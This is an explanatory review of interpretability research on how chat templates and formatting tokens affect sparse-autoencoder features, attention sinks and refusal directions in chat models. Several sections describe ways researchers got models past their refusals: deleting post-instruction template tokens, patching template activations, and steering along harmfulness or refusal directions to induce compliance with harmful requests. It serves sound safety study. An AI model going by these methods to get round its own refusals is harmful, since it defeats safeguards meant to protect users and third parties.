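# How chat templates and formatting tokens shape the features found in language models

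## What is a chat template, and how do researchers look for features in a model that uses one?

A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into the single string of tokens a chat model reads. Tokens are the words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks that a language model works with, each with its own number in a vocabulary. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly plain text, so it continues whatever text it receives. They then tune it on conversations to make a chat model (also called an instruct model), which answers questions. A string of tokens isn't divided into speakers or turns, so the template marks them by putting special tokens around each message and adding a word for the speaker's role. It often also places a system prompt at the front, which is a message that sets instructions or a character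 for the assistant.

Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between its input and its output. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. A direction together with its strength on each token is a feature, and researchers hope that many features match something a person can name, such as French text or a question about medicine. Training a dictionary takes a lot of computing, so researchers like to reuse published ones. Many of those were trained on base models processing web text, but the models people worry about are chat models processing templated conversations. Whether a base model's dictionary works on a chat model depends on how the template affects the internal vectors and how much the tuning changed the model.

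### One exchange as two token strings

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes ChatML (Chat Markup Language), a format from OpenAI, as an early attempt at a standard. Alibaba's Qwen models use a version of it. Google's Gemma models have their own format, which Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes for Gemma 3 and earlier. The table shows the string each template produces for the system prompt "Answer in one word.", the question "What is the capital of France?", and a reply that begins "Paris". Each string reads from top to bottom, with the special tokens in words.

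| Stretch of the string | ChatML | Gemma, up to Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning of sequence | one special token, in models that have one | one special token |
| Opening | start-of-turn token, the word "system", newline | start-of-turn token, the word "user", newline |
| System prompt | Answer in one word. | Answer in one word. |
| Join | end-of-turn token, newline, start-of-turn token, the word "user", newline | blank line |
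| Question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| Cue for the reply | end-of-turn token, newline, start-of-turn token, the word "assistant", newline | end-of-turn token, newline, start-of-turn token, the word "model", newline |
| Reply | Paris, then an end-of-turn token | Paris, then an end-of-turn token |

The start-of-turn and end-of-turn tokens are the turn delimiters, and the words "system", "user", "assistant" and "model" are the role markers. The template also fixes the newlines. The ChatML string contains thirteen template tokens and about a dozen tokens of written content, so in a short prompt about half of the positions belong to the template.

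Role words such as "user" appear many times in a base model's training text, but the delimiters may not appear there at all. *Breaking the Block* (2025), a paper on SAEs for instruct models, lists the token numbers for the Qwen series. The word "user" is token 872, an ordinary entry that is common in text about software. The two delimiters are tokens 151,644 and 151,645, near the end of the vocabulary, where developers put reserved entries.

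The last five tokens before the reply make the model answer. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a string. If the string stops at the end of the question, the model may continue the user's message. Hugging Face's software adds these tokens when the caller asks for them. It can also accidentally add a second beginning-of-sequence token if someone formats the text first and then tokenizes it with the default settings.

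Templates also differ in larger ways. Gemma had no system role before Gemma 4, so system text went inside the user's turn, as in the table. Gemma 4 adds a system turn and new delimiters, according to Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, so a string written for Gemma 3 is wrong for Gemma 4. Chat models built from the same base model can also use different templates. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B both come from Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B-Instruct puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message, while Zephyr-7B marks every speaker with a role tag. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from, notes that Qwen2.5-Instruct's template inserts a default system message when the caller supplies none, so a researcher who sends the model only a question is also sending a system prompt.

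### How the tokens acquire a meaning

A delimiter's token number is arbitrary, and the model learns during tuning that it means "the user starts speaking here". Developers put every training conversation into the template and train the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. However, they usually mask the prompt, so that only the assistant's reply counts towards the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces). Training then changes how the model treats a delimiter in the user's turn only as far as the change helps predict the reply. By contrast, the model is trained directly to predict the end-of-turn token after the reply, because it has to produce that token to stop.

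In an exercise by Lambert, the student fine-tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on a small set of human-written conversations and prints its answers every 50 steps to see how they change. At first the answers ramble, repeat the prompt and contain malformed role markers. A few hundred steps later, the model gives short answers to the same prompts and stops where it should.

Models differ in how much the delimiters appeared in their training text before tuning. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In models with separate input and output embeddings, a token that never occurs in the training text gets no useful update to its input embedding, which either stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this to look for under-trained tokens. They checked the method on OLMo v1.7,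 whose training data is public, and found that their measures tracked how often each token had appeared. Many models contained untrained special tokens, usually on purpose, so that developers can tune the model later without changing its vocabulary. Some tokens that they expected to be untrained had evidently occurred in the training text. This is probably because web guides and code about language models include the tokens as text, and the tokenizer converts that text into the actual special tokens.

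The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the developers gave the chat tokens random embeddings before pretraining and left them unchanged until a later stage called mid-training. This worked for the smaller model, but in the larger one the mismatch with ordinary embeddings made training unstable. The developers fixed this by setting each chat token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces its name would split into, then running 100 warm-up steps with most of the network frozen. Gemma is an intermediate case. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports that the Gemma 3 4B base model has the turn delimiters in its vocabulary but no chat template, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that base and chat models share one tokenizer but end their output with different tokens.

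Instruction tuning changes a model's token embeddings, among other things. *DKL* (2026) trains an add-on for a base model and then uses it on the chat version. It found that the two models' embeddings differ strongly for certain tokens, often those introduced during instruction tuning, so it trains the add-on with the chat model's embeddings from the start. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) similarly copies the special tokens' weights from the original chat model when adapting it to a new language.

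Some base models, however, have already been trained on conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model family with public training data, whose developers put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the last part of base training. They first tried several formats. When the data contained the real chat delimiters, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0. When the same template was spelled out in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to emit the special tokens in its answers, which mostly broke the scoring program. The developers settled on plain blank lines between messages, so an Olmo 3 base model has been trained on many conversations, but without the chat delimiters.

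*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all the Qwen2.5 base models it tested readily answer questions without a template. It also notes that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data included question-answer pairs from chat models. The paper hypothesizes that the models can do this because pretraining joined each question directly to its answer. This is consistent with the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores on mathematics, which are highest with no template.

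*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), however, reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish on chat-formatted prompts, and concludes that the chat format is a product of later training rather than a property of the base weights. But that result comes from one small checkpoint. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, also a base model, averaged 24.2 on five mathematics benchmarks under Qwen's own chat template, which a model producing gibberish could not do. Researchers who want to run a base model on templated text therefore need to check that particular model first. There is less evidence for Gemma. The Gemma 4 report lists web documents, code, images and audio as pretraining data, and web documents can contain any amount of dialogue.

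### Activations, and why position matters

Inside the model, every token position carries a vector that the layers revise in turn. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process as follows, leaving out details such as normalization. For the token $t_i$ at position $i$,

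$$x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$$

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The stream starts as the token's embedding. At each layer $l$, attention adds information from positions 1 to $i$, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, adds something computed from position $i$ alone. This attention is called causal because it doesn't use positions after $i$.

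The final newline of the cue for the reply has the same embedding in every conversation, so two prompts with different questions enter the first layer with identical vectors at that position. If their activations there differ ten layers later, attention must have brought in the difference, because the MLP at each position processes only that position's vector. The activations at the newline can therefore hold information about the whole question, the system prompt and anything else before it, although the token itself carries none. Experiments are needed to show whether a given model does put information there.

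The delimiter and role marker before the user's first question, by contrast, have the same activations whatever the question is, because the model can't attend to later tokens. They can reflect only the system prompt, if there is one before them. In the second turn, the same kinds of token come after the first question and answer, so they can hold information about both.

Arditi and colleagues call the template tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply "post-instruction tokens". Both templates in the table have five of them, and *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) also examines five positions in each model it studies. One advantage of these tokens is that they stay the same whatever the user writes. If researchers compare a model's activations at the last word of a harmful request and the last word of a harmless one, some of the difference will be due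 to the words themselves. At a newline in the template, the token is the same for both requests, and the model is about to begin its answer.

### From activations to features

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, and the single numbers rarely mean anything a person can state. An SAE looks for directions that do. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give the standard form. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, where $M$ is much larger than $d$,

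$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e)$$

$$\hat{x} = f(x)\,W_d + b_d = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,W_{d,i} + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength $f_i$ for every feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest positive. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the surviving directions $W_{d,i}$, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant $b_d$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ with few features active, by minimizing

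$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Some designs enforce sparsity inside $\sigma$ instead. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and zeroes the others, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every strength below a learned threshold.

Three numbers describe how good a dictionary is. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error of the reconstructions, divided by the squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar{x}$, with both sums taken over many tokens:

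$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 is a perfect copy, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time.

Suppose $d = 2$, the dictionary has four features, and the activation is (4, 3). The encoder returns strengths of 1, 0, 4 and 0. If the first feature's direction is (1, 0), the third's is (0.6, 0.8) and $b_d$ is zero, the reconstruction is 1 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.4, 3.2). Two features are active, so this token counts as 2 in the L0 average. The error is (0.6, −0.2), with a squared length of 0.40. If the mean activation is (2, 1), the activation's squared distance from the mean is 8, and the squared error is 0.40 / 8, or 5 per cent, of that.

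Suppose that nine tokens in a prompt are like this one, each with a squared error of 0.40, and the tenth is a turn delimiter, equally far from the mean, with a squared error of 6. The FVU of the whole prompt is only (9 × 0.40 + 6) / 80 = 0.12, even though the dictionary misses three quarters of the variance on the delimiter. An average over all tokens can hide a failure on the few that belong to the template, so anyone drawing conclusions from those tokens needs the FVU for them alone.

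The third number, loss recovered, measures the effect on the model's predictions. The researcher replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the model run on, and compares its loss with two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the untouched model's loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. With losses of 2.0 for the model, 10.0 for zeros and 2.4 for reconstructions, the dictionary recovers 7.6 / 8, or 95 per cent, of the loss. This percentage makes the reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer's activations damages the model so badly that the baseline is easy to beat. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 is a considerable drop in quality.

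To find out what a feature is about, which these numbers don't show, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, gather the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and have a person or another language model write a short label for what they share. The label depends on which texts are in the collection. *Breaking the Block* reports that in a dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one feature had an average strength of 7.12 on the special token that opens a role header, while the next strongest feature had only 0.80. Someone labelling that feature from ordinary web pages would never see the token it responds to most, and would have to describe it from its weaker firings on other text. The subtitle of *Steering grids* points to a further limit, that a label from top contexts may name "an activation regime rather than a causal axis". Such a label describes when the feature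 fires, but not how the output would change if someone turned the feature up.

### Four mismatches

A dictionary can give odd results on a chat model for at least four reasons. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together and each causes poor reconstructions or strange features.

| Mismatch | What differs | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| No template | The chat model reads bare text | Same weights and messages, with and without the template |
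| Wrong template | The chat model reads a format other than its own | Same weights and messages, in both formats |
| Dictionary trained on other text | The SAE learned from, say, web pages, and the researcher applies it to conversations | Two dictionaries for one model, each from a different kind of text |
| Dictionary trained on another checkpoint | The SAE learned from, say, the base model, and the researcher applies it to the chat model | One dictionary on identical strings, run through both models |

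Without the template, a chat model receives input in a format it did not see during tuning. Google's first report on its Gemma models, *Gemma* (2024), warns that a model can still produce coherent output without the format, but that the output will very likely be worse. *As a Language Model* (2026) runs the same weights with and without the template, in both base and chat models, to separate the effects of the format from those of tuning.

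A wrong template can hurt a model's performance more than no template. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9 on the five mathematics benchmarks with the template from DeepSeek's R1 work, compared with 24.2 with Qwen's own template. Most errors are smaller, such as a doubled beginning-of-sequence token, a missing cue for the reply, or a default system message that is present in an experiment but not in its control. These errors may still change the features, because every later position can attend to a stray token.

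The two dictionary mismatches concern the SAE and can occur even when the prompt is correct. A base model and its chat version have activations of the same width, so a dictionary for one runs on the other without adjustment or an error message. Researchers moving an SAE between models of different sizes have to address the mismatch. Chen and colleagues had to learn a mapping to move an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one, and even then it did worse than an SAE trained on the larger model. Some researchers avoid choosing between checkpoints by training a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models.

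Researchers who reuse a base-model dictionary on a chat model usually give the chat model templated prompts. This changes both the text and the checkpoint, so either could be the cause of a bad FVU. Comparisons of behaviour have the same problem. *Steering grids* counted how often certain words appeared when Qwen3-1.7B answered introspective questions. "Experience" appeared in 15 per cent of the base model's answers and 35 per cent of the chat model's, and "philosophy" rose from under 9 per cent to 34 per cent. But the base model was given raw prompts and the chat model templated ones, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison mixes the effect of tuning with that of the format. Using the template for both would probably not have worked, because the base model produces gibberish when given templated prompts. With a base model like this one, a researcher who wants to use the same format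 for both has to choose between plain text, which is unfamiliar to the chat model, and templated text, which is unfamiliar to the base model.

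## What does a model compute at the template's own tokens?

Template tokens differ from message words in two ways. Some, mainly at the start of the string, have enormous activations and receive attention from every later position, although they hold little or no information about the conversation. Others, mainly those that cue the reply, collect information about the message before them.

Both effects come from the way attention works. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own weights. For the token at position $T$, a head's output is

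$$o_T = \sum_{i \le T} A_{T,i}\, v_i, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V, \qquad \sum_{i \le T} A_{T,i} = 1$$

The value $v_i$ is what the head can copy from position $i$, and the weight $A_{T,i}$ sets how much of it the head copies. The weights add up to 1, so the head has to put weight on some position even when no earlier token is relevant.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

Much of the spare attention weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sink as a token of little meaning that gets a disproportionate share of the attention from later tokens, typically in the middle layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first token was the most common sink in the models it examined, but newlines, full stops, commas and words such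 as "the" and "of" also acted as sinks. A chat template has several candidates near its start, including the beginning-of-sequence token and the newline after the first role marker, and researchers have to measure which of them a given model uses.

Sinks usually occur with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few of a vector's several thousand channels, often several orders of magnitude above the normal level. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how massive activations lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models. Before each attention layer, the model normalizes the vector, roughly by dividing each value by the root mean square of all the values. Suppose one of a vector's 4,096 channels holds 1,000 and the rest hold values near 1 or −1. The root mean square is about 15.7, so normalization turns the large value into about 64 and shrinks the others to about 0.06 in magnitude.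 The normalized vector is therefore nearly constant, whatever the small channels contained, and a head can learn to put its attention weight at that position when no other token is relevant to it.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the extreme values appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction through the later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel* traces the trigger to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward layer. When that channel's value is high enough (or low enough, in some models), the layer's output contains a massive activation.

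Attention sinks and massive activations can appear without chat tuning. GPT-2 has no chat template, yet *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that its values at the first position have a long tail far beyond the range at all other positions. Sinks and massive activations are less closely linked in hybrid models, which replace some standard attention layers with linear ones that need less compute. The paper on hybrid attention found that sink tokens in these models ranked lower in magnitude, and that the token with the largest activation changed more often from one layer to the next.

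The first token complicates feature extraction. If the template fixes it, its activation never changes, so no feature there can describe what the user wrote, yet it can dominate an average. In a prompt of 100 tokens, where the first has the vector from the example above and the other 99 have ordinary values near 1 or −1, the first token accounts for about 70 per cent of the total squared distance from the mean. A dictionary that reproduced this one vector and gave the mean for every other token would have an FVU of about 0.3. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, leave out the beginning-of-sequence token because they found its abnormally large activations uninformative. A base model and its chat version may also have different numbers of such outlier tokens, which makes it harder to move a dictionary from one to the other.

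### Harmfulness and refusal at two positions

Most research on post-instruction tokens, which come between the user's message and the reply, is about refusal. Refusal is easy to study because it usually shows in the first word or two of the reply.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last post-instruction token, which ends the prompt. Both positions can attend to the entire instruction. The experiments used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

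When a model behaves as its developers intended, it refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. If its activations differ between the two, the difference could reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the coming refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the model's mistakes. They collected plainly worded requests and sorted them into four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmful ones that it accepted, and harmless ones that it refused. The first two groups gave them two reference clusters, with centres $\mu_{\text{refused harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}$. They then checked which cluster each mistake was closer to. One of their measures, for a mistake with activation $h$, amounts to

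$$s(h) = \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h,\ \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If a position's activations reflect harmfulness, $s$ should be high for harmful requests that the model accepted and low for harmless requests that it refused. If they reflect refusal, it should be the other way round.

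At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last post-instruction token, these mistakes grouped by whether the model accepted or refused. The paper also examined neighbouring positions, which in Llama 2 meant all the post-instruction tokens and three tokens before them. When the results were averaged over the middle layers, only the last instruction token showed grouping by harmfulness in all the models.

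Part of this result is expected, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last post-instruction token. By the final layer, the activation there has to differ between a reply starting with "Sorry" and one starting with "Sure". At the last instruction token, harmful requests may group together partly because they share subjects and vocabulary, whether or not the model represents their harmfulness.

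*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises a further objection to its own interpretation, which is that the model may accept some harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless. The last post-instruction token would then still group requests by how harmful the model judges them to be, even when that judgment is wrong. The grouping can't rule this out, so the paper turns to an intervention.

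### The reply inversion test

The intervention uses two directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the last post-instruction token. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2, so they are nearly at right angles.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary refusal doesn't show which direction caused it. To separate the two, the reply inversion test adds an instruction after the request to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A refusal-like word then means that the request is harmless. The table shows the typical answers.

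| Request | Without steering | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model call a harmless request harmful, and subtracting it does the reverse. For the refusal direction, the result on harmless requests is weak evidence, because the model answers "No" with or without it. The result on harmful requests is more informative, because adding the direction switches the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction made requests seem more harmful, "Certainly" should become even more likely. The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of refusal, regardless of what they mean in context.

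A reader commenting on an online version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. One of the authors agreed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of "No" answers, and suggested that the direction may be shallow, meaning that it directly elicits refusal words. The author expected that without the two prescribed answers, steering would produce a mixture of real refusals and replies similar to "No". "Refusal direction" may therefore be too strong a name.

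Other results suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. They also built a classifier on this signal and tested it on harmful requests whose persuasive wording had got past Qwen2's refusals. It classified 75 per cent of them correctly, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content.

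The signal doesn't seem to depend on a model having learned to refuse. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. These included base models and models whose refusal behaviour had been removed. Most had between 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters, though the Qwen3.5 tests extended to 9 billion. The boundary shows that the information is present, but a model may not use it when choosing a reply.

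### Where the last token gets its information

The grouping results describe what two positions contain, but they don't show which earlier positions the last token draws on when the model chooses its first word. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The study divided each prompt into the instruction and the template region (the tokens after the instruction).

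The researchers first compared attention weights between harmful and harmless requests, paired so that both had the same number of tokens. For each head, they summed the weight that the last position gives to each region, then subtracted the harmless total from the harmful one. Large increases in attention to the template region were more common than large decreases, while for the instruction large decreases were more common. In one head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the last newline attended strongly to the word "tea" when the request was about green tea. When the request was about getting past plagiarism detection software, it attended to the role marker "assistant".

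A shift like this may mean that the head is copying information from "assistant", or that it has stopped copying from the instruction and is attending to "assistant" by default, as heads do with an attention sink. The attention weights look the same in both cases.

Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching to change the values that the heads copy. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the values in one region with those from the harmless partner and left the other region's values alone. They didn't patch the last position, because the outcome measure is computed there. Each patched position had a counterpart because the paired requests were the same length.

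They measured the outcome with a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by its projection onto one direction. They took the direction from the difference between the mean final-layer activations on harmless and harmful requests. In cross-validation, the probe told the two kinds of request apart with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent. The researchers ranked the heads by the effect of patching both regions, then patched one region at a time, starting with the most important heads and adding more.

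Patching a small number of heads in the template region moved the score a long way towards compliance. Patching the instruction did little, and in most of the models a large gap remained as the number of heads grew. The information must originally come from the instruction, since the template tokens are identical in every prompt. The results therefore suggest that earlier template tokens collect information from the instruction and the last token copies it from them.

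Leong and colleagues also used separate probes at the five post-instruction positions to track information about harmfulness through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some harmful requests were worded to disguise the harm, but the model still refused them. At the positions from "assistant" to the last newline, the probes classified few of these requests as harmful in the early layers. The share rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off close to the share for undisguised harmful requests.

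The paper describes this information as harmfulness, but its probes can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because they come from comparing ordinary harmful requests, which models nearly always refuse, with ordinary harmless ones, which models nearly always answer. Given the results of Zhao and colleagues, much of what the probes detect at the template tokens may be that the model is about to refuse.

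The patching result also relies on a probe score as a proxy for the model's actual replies. This is less of a concern because changing the template values while the models wrote full replies also made them comply with harmful requests more often. Leong and colleagues don't claim that every safety-tuned model relies on the template region. Information about harmfulness is also present outside that region, since probes from the middle layers (layer 14 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct) still separated harmful from harmless text fairly well over the first 50 tokens of the reply.

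### What happens when the template tokens are missing

Before their main study, Zhao and colleagues deleted the post-instruction tokens and found that chat models refused far fewer harmful instructions. They took this as a sign that refusal probably forms at those tokens, at least in some cases. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives similar examples in which STAR-1, a safety-tuned reasoning model, rejects harmful prompts inside the normal template but complies with them when the template is removed.

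However, deleting template tokens changes several things, any of which could reduce refusals. It removes the positions where refusal might form, but also the cue for a reply, so the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The resulting format was rare or absent during tuning. The model must also predict the first word of its reply from the activation at the last word of the instruction, where tuning never trained it to begin an answer.

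Yeo and colleagues used SAE features to study the problem in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. From each layer they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, and from this combined set they kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of a refusal. They repeated the search for seven categories of harm. They treated the features found in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and the others as features for particular kinds of harm.

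The refusal features were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Deleting those tokens made both models refuse much less often and made the refusal features much weaker. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the models refused less because the input was unfamiliar, and not necessarily because the refusal features were missing. On that reading, the drop in refusals is not clear evidence that refusal forms at the template tokens.

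They report no measurement that separates the two causes, so this remains their judgement. Weaker features may have reduced the refusals, or the unfamiliar format may have both weakened the features and reduced the refusals. Their choice of features may also be biased. If their refusal direction came from activations at the template tokens, as such directions often do, the search would favour features that are active there.

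*DeShortcut-Align* doesn't settle the matter either. The paper trains a model to behave consistently when formatting cues change, and that model still refuses without the template, so refusal doesn't require template tokens. But the training also makes prompts without a template familiar, so both explanations predict this result. The STAR-1 examples are evidence against one version of the unfamiliar-input explanation, because the model wrote harmful answers instead of just continuing the user's text. These are only a handful of illustrative cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

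In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues left the template in place, multiplied the activity of the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features on the final template tokens. The activity of the refusal features fell by 48 per cent in Gemma and 51 per cent in Llama. Changing 100 times as many features, chosen at random, lowered it by only 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. The harm features evidently help to activate the refusal features. But the researchers applied such changes at every position, including the template tokens, so the result doesn't show that harm features on the words of the request affect refusal features on the template.

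In Gemma, at least, harm features also matter at the template tokens. Yeo and colleagues compared disguised harmful requests with plainly worded versions, and the large changes in Gemma's harm features were mainly at the final template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last word of the request and refusal in the template, but this division may be less sharp in some models, or may look less sharp through SAE features.

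### What patching can show that deletion can't

Patching keeps every token in place, so the model still receives a complete prompt in its usual format. It also lets researchers combine the instruction from one prompt with the template activations from another. The table gives the outcomes that two simple accounts predict.

| Instruction values from | Template values from | If the last token draws on the template | If the last token draws on the instruction |
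|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Harmful request | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful request | Harmless request | Complies | Refuses |
| Harmless request | Harmful request | Refuses | Complies |
| Harmless request | Harmless request | Complies | Complies |

The accounts predict different results only in the two mixed rows, and Leong and colleagues tested both. Changing the template values moved the score towards compliance, while changing the instruction values left it close to refusal, as the first account predicts. A deletion experiment compares the top row with a prompt that has no template values and so isn't in the table.

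Patching can also narrow down which tokens and layers matter. Researchers can change the activations at a single token, such as the role marker, in a few layers and see whether the outcome changes. They can also copy an activation from the last word of a harmful instruction to the final newline of a harmless prompt. If the model then called the request harmful in the reply inversion test, information about harm would be usable at the template position too. A refusal alone would be harder to interpret, because steering along either direction also causes refusals.

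A similar intervention could settle the question that Yeo and colleagues left open. Researchers would keep the full template, so the format stays familiar, but lower the refusal features on its final tokens to the level they have when the template tokens are deleted. If refusals fell as far as they do after deletion, the weaker features would be enough to explain the drop. If refusals stayed common, the unfamiliar format would be the better explanation.

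Patching can create combinations that never occur in normal use, such as a harmful instruction followed by template activations from a harmless one, and the model may respond to the conflict itself. Patching can also have little effect because the same information is present elsewhere. When Leong and colleagues patched the instruction, the template tokens still contained information from the original one. The small effect of that patch therefore shows only that the last token no longer depends much on information taken directly from the words of the request, not that those words are unimportant.

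## How do role markers and system prompts change the features that are active?

A role marker may activate a feature on the marker itself or throughout one speaker's turn. It may also change how the model represents the words in that turn, so that the same sentence has different activations in a user's message and in an assistant's reply.

Users and assistants write differently, so a comparison of real messages mixes the effect of the marker with the effect of the writing. To isolate the marker, researchers have to keep the words fixed and compare the activations at each word $t$:

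$$\Delta_t = x_t^{\text{assistant}} - x_t^{\text{user}}$$

If $\Delta_t$ is about the same vector at every word, one feature that stays active throughout the turn can explain it. If it varies from word to word, the marker also changes how the model processes the content. If it is zero at every word, the marker affects only its own tokens.

### Features for header and turn tokens

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, lists a candidate marker feature for each of two chat models. Each feature has two automatic labels that conflict.

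| Feature | Label from a Gemini model | Label from a GPT-5 model | Share of tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 15, number 28,247 | "code" | role and header tokens, and other conversation formatting | 0.336% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 15, number 49,375 | "2" | special tokens that mark the start, and sometimes the end, of an assistant message or turn | 0.133% |

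The Gemini labels are based on the passages on which each feature fires most strongly. Both dictionaries come from *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi, 2025), which notes that Neuronpedia takes these passages only from pretraining text. Chat headers are rare in such text, which may explain the label "code".

The GPT-5 labels may be wrong too. Neuronpedia shows no example activations for either feature, so a reader can't check the labels there. The words each feature makes more likely don't help to check them either. For the Llama feature, they include "motorcycle" and "partnerships", and the effects are tiny.

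Automatic labels are useful for finding candidate marker features, but someone still has to run the model on templated conversations and count how often each candidate fires on headers and how often it fires elsewhere. Changing "user" to "assistant" in a header would then show whether the feature responds to one role or to any header. *Breaking the Block* gives better evidence than automatic labels that marker features exist, because it measured a feature's strength directly on the header token.

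### Features that last through a turn

A feature that stays active across many tokens is easy to miss in an ordinary SAE, because every token has its own set of active features and many of them concern wording or syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary alternative that trains an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn. In a turn of 100 tokens, a feature with strength 50 on one token adds as much to the average as one with strength 0.5 on every token.

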